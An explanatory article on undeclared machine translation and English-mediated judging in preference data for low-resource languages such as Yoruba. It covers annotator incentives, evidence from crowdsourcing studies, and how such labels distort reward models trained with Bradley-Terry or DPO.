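# Machine-Translated Answers Passed Off as Native Preference Data in Low-Resource Languages

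## Native preference data and undeclared machine translation

Preference data records which of two or more answers to a prompt a person preferred. Developers use it to train chatbots and other language models, usually after training them on demonstrations, which are answers people wrote for the model to imitate. English has plenty of both. A low-resource language has little digital text and few available annotators, even if many people speak it, so developers must find speakers and ask or pay them to write and judge answers.

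Some of these annotators work in English and put the text through machine translation. The result is undeclared translation when someone submits or releases it as native-authored. Researchers have rarely measured this directly in low-resource preference data. Most of what they know comes from better-resourced languages, other kinds of task, or data whose makers openly translated it.

### One prompt, done honestly and otherwise

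Yoruba, a West African language, has tens of millions of speakers, but *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) classes it as low-resource. In an invented Yoruba prompt, a user writes that her grandmother arrives on Saturday and asks for a short message telling the cousins to come and greet her.

In honest data collection, a Yoruba speaker reads the prompt and writes the message in Yoruba, which makes the message a demonstration. Singh and colleagues note that the Yoruba pronoun that roughly means "they" can also refer respectfully to one person. Speakers would ordinarily use it for a grandmother, and this speaker does so without having to think.

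The project next needs two answers to compare. Suppose answer A uses the respectful pronoun, answer B uses the plain singular one, and they are otherwise about equally good. A second speaker reads both in Yoruba, finds B rude and picks A. The two answers and the speaker's choice form a preference pair.

Both annotators can use machine translation as a shortcut. The first can write the message in English, or get one from a chatbot, and paste it into a translation tool. English "she" doesn't mark respect, so the tool may produce either pronoun, and an annotator in a hurry submits whichever one it produces. The second annotator can translate A and B into English and compare the translations. If both pronouns are translated as "she", the difference that should have decided the comparison is lost, and the annotator will choose on some other basis, perhaps which English version reads more smoothly.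 If the respectful pronoun is translated as "they", A may look like the answer with a mistake in it.

The second shortcut is judging the answers through English. This doesn't change the answers, but it makes the record of which one is better unreliable, even if both are excellent native Yoruba.

### How a model learns from these records

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked in 35 languages, and describes the standard training recipe. Training starts with the demonstrations. The model learns to predict each reply word by word, so it also learns to imitate any odd wording in the reply.

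Developers then use the preference pairs to train a reward model to score answers as the annotators would. Kilcher and colleagues built theirs from a language model by swapping its last layer for one that outputs a single number. In the final stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and further training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well.

Scores become preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula:

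P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the difference between them, and equal scores give a probability of one half. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The model predicts that annotators would choose A roughly 73 times in 100.

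Training compares that prediction with the recorded verdict, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. A record of "A over B" gives a penalty of 0.31 and changes the scores slightly, while "B over A" gives a penalty of 1.31 and changes them more, in the opposite direction. With enough "B over A" records, B ends up with the higher score and the chatbot learns to write rudely about grandmothers. The formula has no term for how the judge read the answers, so a verdict reached through English counts as much as one reached in Yoruba.

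Rankings multiply the effect because when an annotator ranks four answers, the result is six preference pairs, all based on that annotator's reading.

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same records as training with a reward model, so bad verdicts in those records affect it too.

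### Translationese and post-editing

Translation tools often make mistakes in low-resource languages, but even correct translations differ in regular ways from text originally written in the same language. Linguists call these differences translationese. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, summarises decades of findings that translations tend to be simpler in vocabulary and syntax, more explicit and more conventional, and that they keep traces of the source language. This is true even of professional human translations, and machine translation further reduces the range of words and word forms.

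Post-editing is the correction of machine-translated text by hand. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), a comparison of ways to collect translations, also uses the term for corrections by a model. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an English test question asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". The bleak is a fish, but the translation system rendered the options in Spanish as "discouraged or tired", so neither option was a fish. A professional post-editor restored the fish's name.

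An annotator who translates an answer and then makes repairs of this kind has done real work, but the result is still not native writing. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which machine translations still showed translationese after a person had reviewed and edited them.

Translationese in an answer does not prove that the answer was translated, though. Valentini and colleagues found it in text that two chatbots, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, wrote directly in other languages, with Pashto as the low-resource case. An annotator who has a chatbot write the Yoruba message directly may therefore submit text that looks translated even though nothing was translated. This is undeclared generation, a related problem that may be hard to distinguish from undeclared translation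 by the text alone.

### Four kinds of provenance

A text in a dataset can have come about in four ways that matter here.

- Native-authored text is text that a fluent speaker composed directly in the language. Singh and colleagues asked volunteers for this in the "original annotations" of the Aya Dataset, which make up 138,844 of its 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers.
- Human-translated text began in another language, and a person translated it. For *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of tests in 16 African languages, coordinators recruited professional translators, corrected poor sentences and released payment only after that review. Most translators worked from English, but those for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French, which a careful label would also record.
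- Declared machine translation comes with a statement that a machine translated it, and preferably which machine. It is common in preference data. The developers of the Hebrew model in *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) translated 150,000 English preference examples for DPO. For *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), researchers translated 3,000 English examples into each of five languages, Swahili and Bengali among them. In *Relic* (2025), a study of reward models for Indic languages, the researchers explain that good preference test sets are hard to obtain in the low-resource ones, so they translated three English datasets by machine and reviewed the output by hand.
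- Undeclared machine translation may be word for word the same text as the previous kind. Its label claims that it is native-authored.

The verdict in a preference pair can come from a different language than the answers. When developers translate an English pair into Swahili, for example, they normally keep the original verdict, which records what someone thought of the two English answers. Nobody may have compared the Swahili versions, and a Swahili reader might well choose the other answer if the better one was translated clumsily. A project can also disclose that it kept the original verdicts, and users of openly translated preference data should assume it did unless the documentation describes a new comparison.

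### What a user can do with an honest label

Translated data can still be useful. Kunz cites several studies in which adding it improved models for less-resourced languages. When translated data is declared as such, users can decide where to use it.

The clearest rules on this come from machine translation research. WMT (2026), the annual conference on machine translation, invited contributions of data in under-served languages and set different conditions for different uses. For FLORES+, a set of sentences for testing translation systems, translators must work by hand and may not consult machine output, except in rare cases that they clear in advance. For Seed, a set for training such systems, post-edited machine translation is acceptable if a person has verified all of it. Contributors describe their workflow on a dataset card, a short document that accompanies the data. OLDI's *Translation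 guidelines*, from the initiative that maintains both sets, repeat the rules, and every translator has to acknowledge them. Because the two sets treat post-edited sentences differently, such sentences can be placed correctly only if contributors truthfully report how they were produced.

Labels also help researchers investigate unexpected results. *CAPO* (2025) presents a preference-training method that scored best in every language tested except English. Its developers suspected that this was because they had used post-edited translations from English for the other languages, which might have taught the model preferences slightly different from those in native English data. They did not confirm this, but they could raise the possibility because they knew which data had been translated.

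Singh and colleagues similarly label the test sets they released alongside the Aya Dataset as human-written, machine-translated or human-edited. They warn that poor translation may distort results on the machine-translated set, and recommend reporting those results together with results from one of the other two.

According to OLDI, the terms of several commercial services, including Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT, forbid using their output to train other translation or AI models. A project that unknowingly accepts such output may breach those terms and have no way to tell from its own records.

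Undeclared translation takes away all of these options. It would also distort comparisons that could show how much provenance matters. If a researcher trains one model on "native" answers and another on declared translations, and a third of the "native" answers are really translations, the measured gap between the models will probably be smaller than the true gap.

### Why small annotator pools are hard to check

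An annotator pool is everyone available to write or judge in one language for one project. For a widely spoken language, a project can recruit strangers from a crowdwork platform and have them check one another's work. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, recruited through the platform Prolific for Japanese, French and Australian English. Prolific had too few speakers of the low-resource languages, so a "language lead" for each one recruited annotators directly and also assessed the answers. This arrangement is sensible, but it makes the quality of each language's data depend heavily on one person's care.

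Some annotator pools in the Aya dataset were very small. The median language had 15 annotators, and in 12 languages five or fewer people contributed everything. In Zulu and in Sindhi, a single volunteer did all the writing and editing. Singh and colleagues designed a peer review system in which annotators rate each other's work in the same language, but these two languages had no second annotator to do the rating. The counts are not evidence that either volunteer used machine translation, but if one had, there was no other contributor in that language to notice.

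Repeated judging is also limited by the number of people who can read the language. Kilcher and colleagues list settings for their platform that call for three rankings of each message, which they merge so that no one person's taste decides the outcome. Three independent rankings require three people who can read the message in its original language and who do so instead of reading a translation.

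Organisers often cannot step in themselves. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) reports that in the field's early years, from 2014 to 2018, the researchers building models rarely had lived experience of the languages, and annotation teams sometimes consisted of one person per language. Marivate also argues that people qualified to judge a chatbot's fluency and cultural fit remain exceptionally scarce for many languages. Marivate, who takes part in African language research, surveys selected work rather than providing a count, but the account is consistent with the Aya numbers.

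Organisers who cannot read a text can still check its format. For *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, the team hired professional translators through outside vendors for 109 languages and expressly forbade AI and machine translation. The team and the vendors both checked the results for format and quality. The specific checks they list cover paragraph breaks, digits, emojis, quotation marks and markup tags. Most of these require no knowledge of the language, and a machine translation could pass all of them. The translators may all have followed the rule, but these checks would not detect any who broke it.

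People can break such a rule in good faith. Cases range from plain fraud, where someone who barely knows the language claims to be fluent and collects the fee, to a fluent speaker who went to school in English, finds it easier to type, and drafts in it before translating and correcting the result. The fluent speaker may sincerely regard the text as their own. Instructions can also be incomplete. The OpenAssistant guidelines told volunteers not to paste in unedited text from other sources and named ChatGPT, but they did not mention machine translation, so a volunteer who translated their own answer could think the rule did not apply. Text submitted in good faith is often better too, because the fluent speaker will probably notice and fix the wrong pronoun for the grandmother, while the impostor cannot.

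## Why annotators use machine translation, and how often

Much annotation work pays by the item, so faster annotators earn more per hour. Machine translation speeds up the work for annotators who know the language, and it also lets people do the work without knowing the language. It is much less clear how often annotators use it without saying so. The most direct measurement comes from a small experiment in well-resourced languages.

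### Four ways to produce an answer

For the Yoruba prompt about the grandmother's visit, a fluent speaker who writes the message in English and pastes it into a translation tool may save only a few minutes, mainly because English has no tone marks or dotted letters and is quicker to type. Someone who speaks Yoruba at home but has seldom written it saves more time, because the tool also handles the spelling. Using the tool hides how well the annotator writes Yoruba, but the annotator still has to know what such a message should contain.

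An annotator can also ask a chatbot for the answer in English and translate the reply. This helps little with a two-line message, but for a page on treating a cassava disease, it might turn an hour's work into a few minutes. It would also let someone who knows neither cassava nor Yoruba complete the item without revealing it.

An annotator can also skip the translation step by asking the chatbot to reply in Yoruba. This undeclared generation hides the same gaps in skill, but it depends on how well the chatbot writes the language. Marivate cites AfroBench, a 2025 benchmark of 64 African languages on which the strongest commercial model tested, GPT-4o, averaged only 59%. Models have improved a lot since then, so the shortcut is probably usable in more languages now.

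Some projects supply a machine translation in their own interface and ask annotators to correct it. Annotators are paid the same fee whether they accept a sentence in seconds or spend minutes rewriting it, so they gain by correcting little. Someone who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who cannot read the language. The project knows that a machine wrote the draft, but the translation becomes undeclared if the project later releases the lightly edited text as native writing.

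### Pay and rules

For *Bridging the Gap* (2024), researchers hired 23 translators through the freelance site Upwork to translate a test of common-sense reasoning into eight African languages, including Bambara, Shona and Tsonga. They paid $0.0237 a word and equated this to at least $8.75 an hour, which implies about 370 words an hour. A translator who corrects machine output at twice that speed would earn $17.50 an hour. The average wage in South Africa, home to four of the eight languages, was $7.30.

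The project allowed these translators to use machine translation as long as they checked the output and corrected the errors. The arithmetic is the same for a project that forbids it. The researchers selected translators by self-reported proficiency, Upwork badges, past income on the site and similar criteria. Someone who had submitted corrected machine output for years could do well on all of these.

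Some platforms use pay and penalties to discourage annotators from copying machine translations. Flitto, a crowdsourced translation platform, awards points only for items that pass its final review. Its guide bans machine translation for the task it covers and warns that high similarity to machine output can end a contract immediately. This makes verbatim copying risky, but it also gives annotators a reason to reword the output until it no longer looks copied. Annotators can also work for non-monetary rewards, such as the points Aya's volunteers collected for their contributions.

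The rules also differ between projects. *Bridging the Gap* allowed machine translation, but the instructions for *Uhura* (2024), a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in African languages, told translators not to use Google Translate or ChatGPT and to work offline if possible.

Researchers disagree about what should count as cheating. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 120 who gave a view on when workers may use a language model, 14 said never, while 61 named situations where some help might be acceptable. The most common was polishing grammar or wording, and six mentioned helping non-native speakers. In preference data for a low-resource language, both kinds of help could replace the wording the project is paying for.

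### The Mechanical Turk experiment

In *Beyond Counting Datasets*, Yu, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested how well researchers could collect language data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small tasks for small fees. They tested English, Spanish, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, which are all well resourced.

In the main task, workers rated Amazon product reviews as very negative, somewhat negative, somewhat positive or very positive. The researchers picked 20 reviews in each language, five each with one, two, four and five stars, and left out three-star reviews as too ambiguous. To take part, workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks and had to be in the United States or one of the five countries with the most speakers of the language.

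In the five languages other than English, workers also had to translate one English sentence, and the instructions forbade online translation tools. The sentence says that Washington, D.C., "formally the District of Columbia", is the capital of the United States but is not in Washington State. The researchers chose it because it was simple but some widely used tools translated it poorly. Native speakers then compared the submissions with the output of Google Translate, Microsoft Bing Translator and DeepL.

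The researchers repeated the experiment in Spanish, German, French and Chinese with workers who held Mechanical Turk's own language qualification, which cost an extra dollar per assignment. They report that 33% of workers without the qualification had copied a machine translation, compared with 7% of those with it. In the table below, "accuracy" means the share of reviews that workers correctly marked as positive or negative, regardless of whether they chose "very" or "somewhat".

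| Language | Copied translations, no qualification | Accuracy, no qualification | Copied translations, with qualification | Accuracy, with qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | no translation task | 77.0% | not run | not run |
| Spanish | 6 of 20 | 51.5% | 0 of 14 | 95.0% |
| German | 11 of 20 | 48.5% | 0 of 4 | 95.0% |
| French | 8 of 20 | 57.0% | 2 of 6 | 100% |
| Japanese | 10 of 20 | 65.5% | not run | not run |
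| Chinese | 5 of 20 | 53.5% | 0 of 3 | 80.0% |

Yu and colleagues report the matches but not the number of translations, which has to be inferred from the study design. Each assignment had ten reviews and one translation, so 200 ratings in a language mean 20 translations. Native speakers' scores for the translations, on a scale from 1 to 3, are consistent with this inference. For example, the qualified Spanish workers averaged 2.36, which is what a total of 33 points across 14 translations would give.

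On these counts, the 33% looks too low. Without the qualification, 40 of 100 translations (40%) matched machine output. The rate is 33% only if the total also includes the 20 English assignments, making it 40 of 120, but the English workers had nothing to translate. The 7% matches the counts (2 of 27). In the four languages that had both versions of the experiment, 30 of 80 translations (38%) matched without the qualification, compared with 2 of 27 with it.

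The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 31% to 50% for the unqualified workers and about 2% to 23% for the qualified ones. The difference is probably real, but the interval for qualified workers is too wide to show whether they copy rarely or fairly often.

Matching also misses some copying, because submissions from workers who used a fourth system or reworded the output might not match anything. It could occasionally flag an honest worker, since a simple sentence has few simple translations. One sample submission in Spanish differs from a native speaker's reference translation by little more than one word.

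#### "Formally" and "formerly"

The most common mistake was reading "formally" as "formerly", which turns the district's official name into an old one. Google Translate made this mistake in German, using the word "früher" ("earlier"). Two of the sample German submissions contain that word and are identical except for a final full stop.

Native speakers made the same mistake when the researchers first asked them to translate the sentence. The two words differ by only two letters, and "formerly" is common after the name of a place. The misread sentence also makes sense, so readers have no reason to check it. The wrong word alone therefore doesn't prove that a worker copied, and identical wording in two long sentences is much better evidence. At least one worker seems to have copied from another source, because a sample in Chinese is a passage about how the district got its name from Christopher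 Columbus, not a translation.

#### The review ratings

Without the language qualification, average accuracy in the five non-English languages was 55.2%, and the German workers scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A worker who pasted the reviews into a translation tool could probably have told positive reviews from negative ones, so scores this low suggest that many workers did not read the reviews in any language. Even in English, workers got nearly a quarter of the reviews wrong.

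This limits how far the 40% figure applies to other projects. It comes from a group that included many careless workers and perhaps many who didn't know the language. It is weak evidence of how often fluent annotators draft in English and tidy up the translation, since those who do would probably have rated the reviews correctly, and their text might not have matched any system's output.

Yu and colleagues then kept only the submissions whose translation matched none of the three systems and was judged at least partly correct by native speakers. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, a little above the English figure. The 63.5% appears to combine workers with and without the qualification, because together they rated 807 of 1,270 non-English reviews correctly. Qualified workers were right about 94% of the time and were more likely to pass the filter, so part of the rise probably comes from their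 larger share of the remaining submissions. The filter removed copied and bad translations together, so the effect of removing only the copies is unknown.

The language qualification worked better but was slow. Tasks in every language were complete within seven hours without it, but with it they expired after four days with 140 of 200 ratings in Spanish, 60 in French, 40 in German and 30 in Chinese. In 2022 Mechanical Turk offered the qualification only in these four languages and Brazilian Portuguese, so someone collecting Zulu or Sindhi data could not have used it.

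### Earlier studies of crowdsourced translation

Researchers turned to Mechanical Turk for translation work because it was cheap. For *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) spent $10 to have workers repeat the quality judgments from a 2008 translation competition. *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Pavlick, Post and colleagues, 2014) describes later research in which a translation system trained on crowdsourced translations performed as well as one trained on professional translations, at a fifth of the cost. The 10% that Yu and colleagues compare with their 33% comes from the 2014 paper's own study.

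Pavlick and colleagues paid 5,281 workers to translate single words from 100 languages into English, at $0.15 for ten words. They displayed the words as images to make copying and pasting harder, although workers could still type them into a translation tool. For the 51 languages that Google Translate then covered, they measured how often each worker's answers matched Google's exactly. They removed the 500 workers (9.5%) with the highest overlap, all above 70%, as probable cheats.

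The rise from 10% to 33% may mean that more workers have started using machine translation, as Yu and colleagues suggest, but the two figures measure different things. Honest translators of single words will often agree with Google, so Pavlick and colleagues had to choose a cut-off, and a different one would have given a different percentage. Their total of 5,281 workers also includes people who worked only in languages the researchers could not check. Workers translated into English in the older study and from English in the newer one, and the other languages differed.

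Some cheating also remained after the removal. 47 workers in countries where few people speak Irish, 36 of them in India, translated Irish words with 71% accuracy, compared with 74% for workers in places where Irish speakers are more likely to live. Swedish showed a similar pattern, and Pavlick and colleagues call such results implausible. They had mixed in words with known answers, but this check catches people who submit nonsense, not people who use a tool that usually translates the words correctly.

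### What exists for low-resource languages

The same study covered Amharic and Sindhi, with very different results. The 99 Amharic workers outside the regions where people are likely to speak the language got 1% of the test words right, and the 16 inside those regions got 14%. For Sindhi, 96 workers in regions where people are likely to speak it got 19% right. Some of these scores may reflect faulty answer keys, since workers in likely regions for Russian scored only 15%. Still, many people evidently accepted paid work in Amharic without knowing the language.

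Google Translate did not cover Amharic or Sindhi at the time, so these workers had little to copy and their lack of skill was obvious. Tools such as the one in *Omnilingual MT* now cover far more languages. Workers who once submitted nonsense in Amharic may now submit passable machine translation, which is harder to notice.

Mechanical Turk is not a realistic source of workers for many of these languages. Yu and colleagues counted active workers on Prolific by first language in January 2022 and found 93,056 for English, 89 for Swahili, 25 for Amharic, and fewer than 25 each for Somali and Pashto. Projects in such languages usually rely on agencies, freelancers or personal contacts, so a rate of machine translation use measured among anonymous workers may not apply to them.

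Professional translations can also be suspected of being machine-generated. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had native speakers review an earlier version of the FLORES+ test sentences. They suspected that a machine had produced a significant part of the Hausa translations, many of which were unclear or incoherent. For instance, the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood was translated as "Iyayen Tsararru", literally "planned parents".

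The reviewers ran the English sentences through Google Translate and compared the results with the published translations. Few matched exactly, but several wrong word choices appeared in both. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Google's system may have changed since the original work and the translators could have used another tool. Some of the new Google translations were better than the published ones.

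The reviewers corrected 632 of 997 Hausa sentences (63.4%) in one part of the dataset but 70 of 1,012 (6.9%) in the other. These correction rates don't measure how much of the text came from a machine. The gap may mean that different translators or procedures produced the two parts, or that the reviewers treated them differently. The dataset had already passed a quality check in which evaluators reviewed a 20% sample and required a score of 90%.

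Another large project found little sign of copying. *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) describes translations into 115 low-resource languages that Google commissioned from an agency it had used for many years. Google told the translators not to use Google Translate and compared their translations with its output. This comparison and two other automatic checks raised concerns in very few languages. This is the best evidence that undeclared machine translation isn't inevitable in such languages.

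However, Google Translate does not support all 115 languages, and a comparison with one system misses copies from others. Caswell and colleagues could not check fluency because trusted native speakers outside the agency were not available for every language, and they report no rate for individual translators. Collectors therefore have no sound planning figure for a low-resource language. The 40% from Mechanical Turk is probably too high for a well-chosen agency, and the Hausa case is a reason not to assume zero.

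### Chatbots and commercial labelling

The experiment by Yu and colleagues predates ChatGPT, which made it easy to generate a whole answer. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models for writing tasks, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended questions. Neither figure is specific to low-resource languages.

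Their own survey included 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of them had seen answers they believed a language model had written. This is a share of researchers, not of workers or answers. Researchers worried about the problem were more likely to respond, but many respondents may have missed such answers, since 60% of those with more than five years' experience reported seeing them, a higher share than among newer researchers.

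Most of the 44 had expected some use of language models, and about three quarters of those who did had taken precautions, usually a warning or an attention check. Most excluded suspicious answers when they found them, but six of the 44 kept them in the data without any label or special treatment. Three respondents in the wider survey said the problem was particularly harmful for low-resource languages. Two thought workers were less likely to use a language model if a task paid fairly, felt meaningful or allowed enough time.

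Better-funded commercial work has the same problem. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of the thousands of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), they had used it on evaluation tasks, and internal rules prohibited ChatGPT, Grammarly and AI detectors. Evaluation is the kind of work that produces preference data, so these cases are more relevant than most of the evidence. They do not establish how common the practice is or whether it differs between languages.

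Payment doesn't always depend on honest work either. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, about a programme in which the labelling company Scale AI supplied supposed experts to train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with "spam", which included gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text, and were often still paid.

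The person doing the work may not be the person the company checked. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Scale AI's platform Outlier. If someone passes a language test and then sells their account, the buyer may not know the language and would then have a strong reason to use machine translation.

Some multilingual projects check their vendors' work. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model answers are in 47 languages, used annotators from outside vendors, who had one live question session a week, and experts, who had two or three. The team systematically compared the two groups' judgments. Such comparisons can reveal a vendor whose judgments are often wrong, but not an annotator who used machine translation and still reached the same judgment as the experts.

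## Judging answers through an English translation

Annotators who read two answers in English translation before comparing them leave only a label, such as "A over B". Unlike a machine-translated answer, a label cannot be examined later for signs of translation.

A judge can easily paste the prompt and both answers into a translation tool, or translate the whole page with the browser's translate button, and then pick the better English version. The dataset stores that choice next to the original answers, as if the judge had read them. How useful the label is depends on which differences between the answers are still visible in English.

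### What survives translation

A translation into English preserves most factual differences between answers. If one answer recommends planting cassava at the start of the rains and the other recommends planting it at the end, a reasonable translation will show the disagreement.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether machine translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Ten of the 20 translations were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants who saw the Spanish translated back into English were right 72% of the time, and they recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones. They also had the original English to compare against. Someone judging two Yoruba answers has no such original, so the translation tool's mistakes look like the writer's.

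Grammatical errors are much less likely to survive translation. In *Grammatical Error Correction through Round-Trip Machine Translation*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) took texts with known errors in five European languages, translated them into English and back with Google Translate, and compared the results with the expected corrections. The round trip made from 33% of those corrections in Czech to 51% in German and Romanian. It probably removed a larger share of the errors, because rewording a sentence can remove an error without producing the expected correction. Some errors may have still been visible in English and been repaired only in the second translation. But many, such as a wrong gender ending on a Romanian adjective, have no English equivalent, so a judge reading the English could not see them.

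Newer translation systems also hide bad spelling. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped neighbouring letters in the words of test sentences and measured how much an automatic quality score fell. Clean French sentences translated into English scored about 89. They estimated that misspelling every word would lower an older model's score by 66 points and GPT-3.5's by only about 6, and GPT-3.5's English stayed fluent. Similarly, *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) found that translation models tended to produce a normal translation even when the words of the source sentence were scrambled.

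Peters and Martins tested only well-resourced languages, and even among those, GPT-3.5 lost about 21 points when translating from Korean. In Zulu or Sindhi, a translation tool may handle errors worse and turn a misspelled word into a wrong fact. The judge would then mark the answer down for a factual error that isn't in the original.

Politeness often disappears completely. French "tu" and "vous" both become "you", just as the two Yoruba pronouns for the grandmother can both become "she".

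Idioms can mislead a judge who reads answers through an English translation. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of translated manuals for farm machinery, describes earlier work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back into English as "tit for tat". An answer drafted in English and machine-translated may therefore look better to this judge than to someone reading it in the low-resource language, while a genuine local proverb may come back as nonsense. Judging through English could thus favour undeclared translation over native writing, although this is inferred from translation research and has not been measured in preference data.

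Survey researchers know these problems well, because they often check translated questionnaires by translating them back. *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) compared this method with native speakers' checks of the actual translations, using material from a 2012 European survey. Back-translation found some real problems but raised many false alarms and missed many problems. People who compared the same English texts also flagged different flaws. *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) gives an example of a missed problem. The German version of "downhearted and depressed" used "depressiv", a word that suggests an illness more than a mood, but the phrase came back as "low and depressed".

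Judges may not notice that they are missing anything. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) studied English speakers who used machine translation to write in Czech and Estonian. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident in the text but did not improve it. So asking judges how confident they are is a poor way to identify those who read only the English.

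### A reward with two parts

A small example shows what this does to a reward model. Suppose that readers value an answer for its content and for how natural it sounds:

r = a × content + b × naturalness

Here a and b are the weights readers give to each quality. In an invented example, a is 1, b is 0.5, and there are three answers. Answer A is fluent, B has the same content in clumsy language, and C is as clumsy as B but slightly more informative.

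| Answer | Content | Naturalness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 1 | 4.0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rewards into choice probabilities. The rewards for A and B differ by 1, so a judge who reads the originals picks A over B 73% of the time. The same judge picks A over C 62% of the time.

Now suppose the judge reads English translations that all sound equally smooth. The judge gives every answer the same naturalness, n, and the second part of the reward cancels:

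r_A − r_B = a × (content_A − content_B) + b × (n − n) = a × (content_A − content_B)

A and B have the same content, so the difference is 0 and the labels split 50/50. Against C, the fluent answer is now chosen only 38% of the time. The formula no longer includes the weight b, so the labels would be the same if readers cared nothing about naturalness (b = 0) or cared about it ten times as much (b = 5).

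Standard training treats each label as a judgment of the original text, so if fluent and clumsy answers are chosen equally often, the reward model will learn that naturalness doesn't matter and set b close to 0. Collecting more labels in the same way only makes that wrong estimate more precise. A chatbot trained with this reward model would write clumsy Yoruba if doing so added a little more content.

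Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general result that covers this case. They studied judges who see only part of what an AI system did, such as a log with the error messages missing. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of what the judges believe about the missing part, some rewards cannot be told apart, because two rewards produce identical choices if their expected values differ by the same constant for everything the judges can observe.

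Changing b in the example does this because it adds the same amount to the judge's estimate for every answer, and that amount cancels in each comparison. A better training method therefore cannot recover b from these labels alone. The information has to come from another source, such as people who read the originals. The same limit applies to DPO.

The result is the same but weaker when only part of the dataset is affected. If half the judges read Yoruba and half read English, A beats B in about 62% of the records. A reward model fitted to that figure would estimate b at about 0.24, less than half its true value.

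Real judges won't split exactly 50/50 when they see no difference. They may prefer the longer answer, the one shown first or the one with smoother English. If B was drafted in English and its English translation seems one point more natural than A's, A's share of preferences falls from 50% to 38%. The reward model would then learn to score clumsy writing higher.

### Whether native readers reject machine translation

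The example assumes that readers prefer native writing, which is plausible when the content is equal and the translation is clumsy, but not guaranteed. Some machine translation is good, as with some of the newer Hausa sentences, and a reader might also choose a translated chatbot answer because it is more complete or because its formal style suits the question. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models used as judges favour machine-translated text, most strongly in low-resource languages, but the models' choices are not evidence of what native readers want.

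A project can measure this preference for its own language by asking trusted readers to compare native and machine-translated answers with the same content, without telling them which is which. Even if the readers prefer the translations or don't care, judging through English is still a problem because it hides their actual preference.

For the same reason, a judge who often picks translated answers hasn't necessarily used a translation tool. Honest judges also disagree a great deal. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured agreement on translation quality with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Scores stayed well below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, and low-resource languages were a particular problem. Rating translations is a different task from choosing between chatbot answers,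 but the result is a good reason not to accuse anyone over a single odd verdict.

### Language learners as annotators

Some aided judging works well. Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Annotation*, recruited 36 people who were learning English, Korean or Indonesian and gave them four tasks:

- deciding whether a review was positive or negative
- deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither
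- marking the names of people, places and other entities
- finding the answer to a question in a passage.

Some learners could use a dictionary, while the others saw a Google translation next to the original text. On average, learners got 7.48 items out of 10 right, compared with 8.53 for native speakers. Learners did best on the reviews and the names. Combining the votes of several learners brought them closer to native speakers, with an average of 21.5 wrong labels in 120, against 19 for native speakers.

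The better tool depended on the language:

| Language | Correct out of 10, with dictionary | Correct out of 10, with machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Korean | 7.77 | 7.11 |
| Indonesian | 8.14 | 7.05 |

Yoo and colleagues conclude that learners of less-resourced languages should use dictionaries, since machine translation is less reliable for those languages. The groups were small and made up of different people, so individual differences may explain some of the gap. Still, learners who used translations for the sentence-comparison task complained that the translations were wrong and got in the way.

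For example, one Korean film review said that the story was difficult but the film was worth watching, with no full stop between the two statements. Google Translate merged them into "Story is difficult to see". The learners marked the review as negative, while the native speakers correctly marked it as positive.

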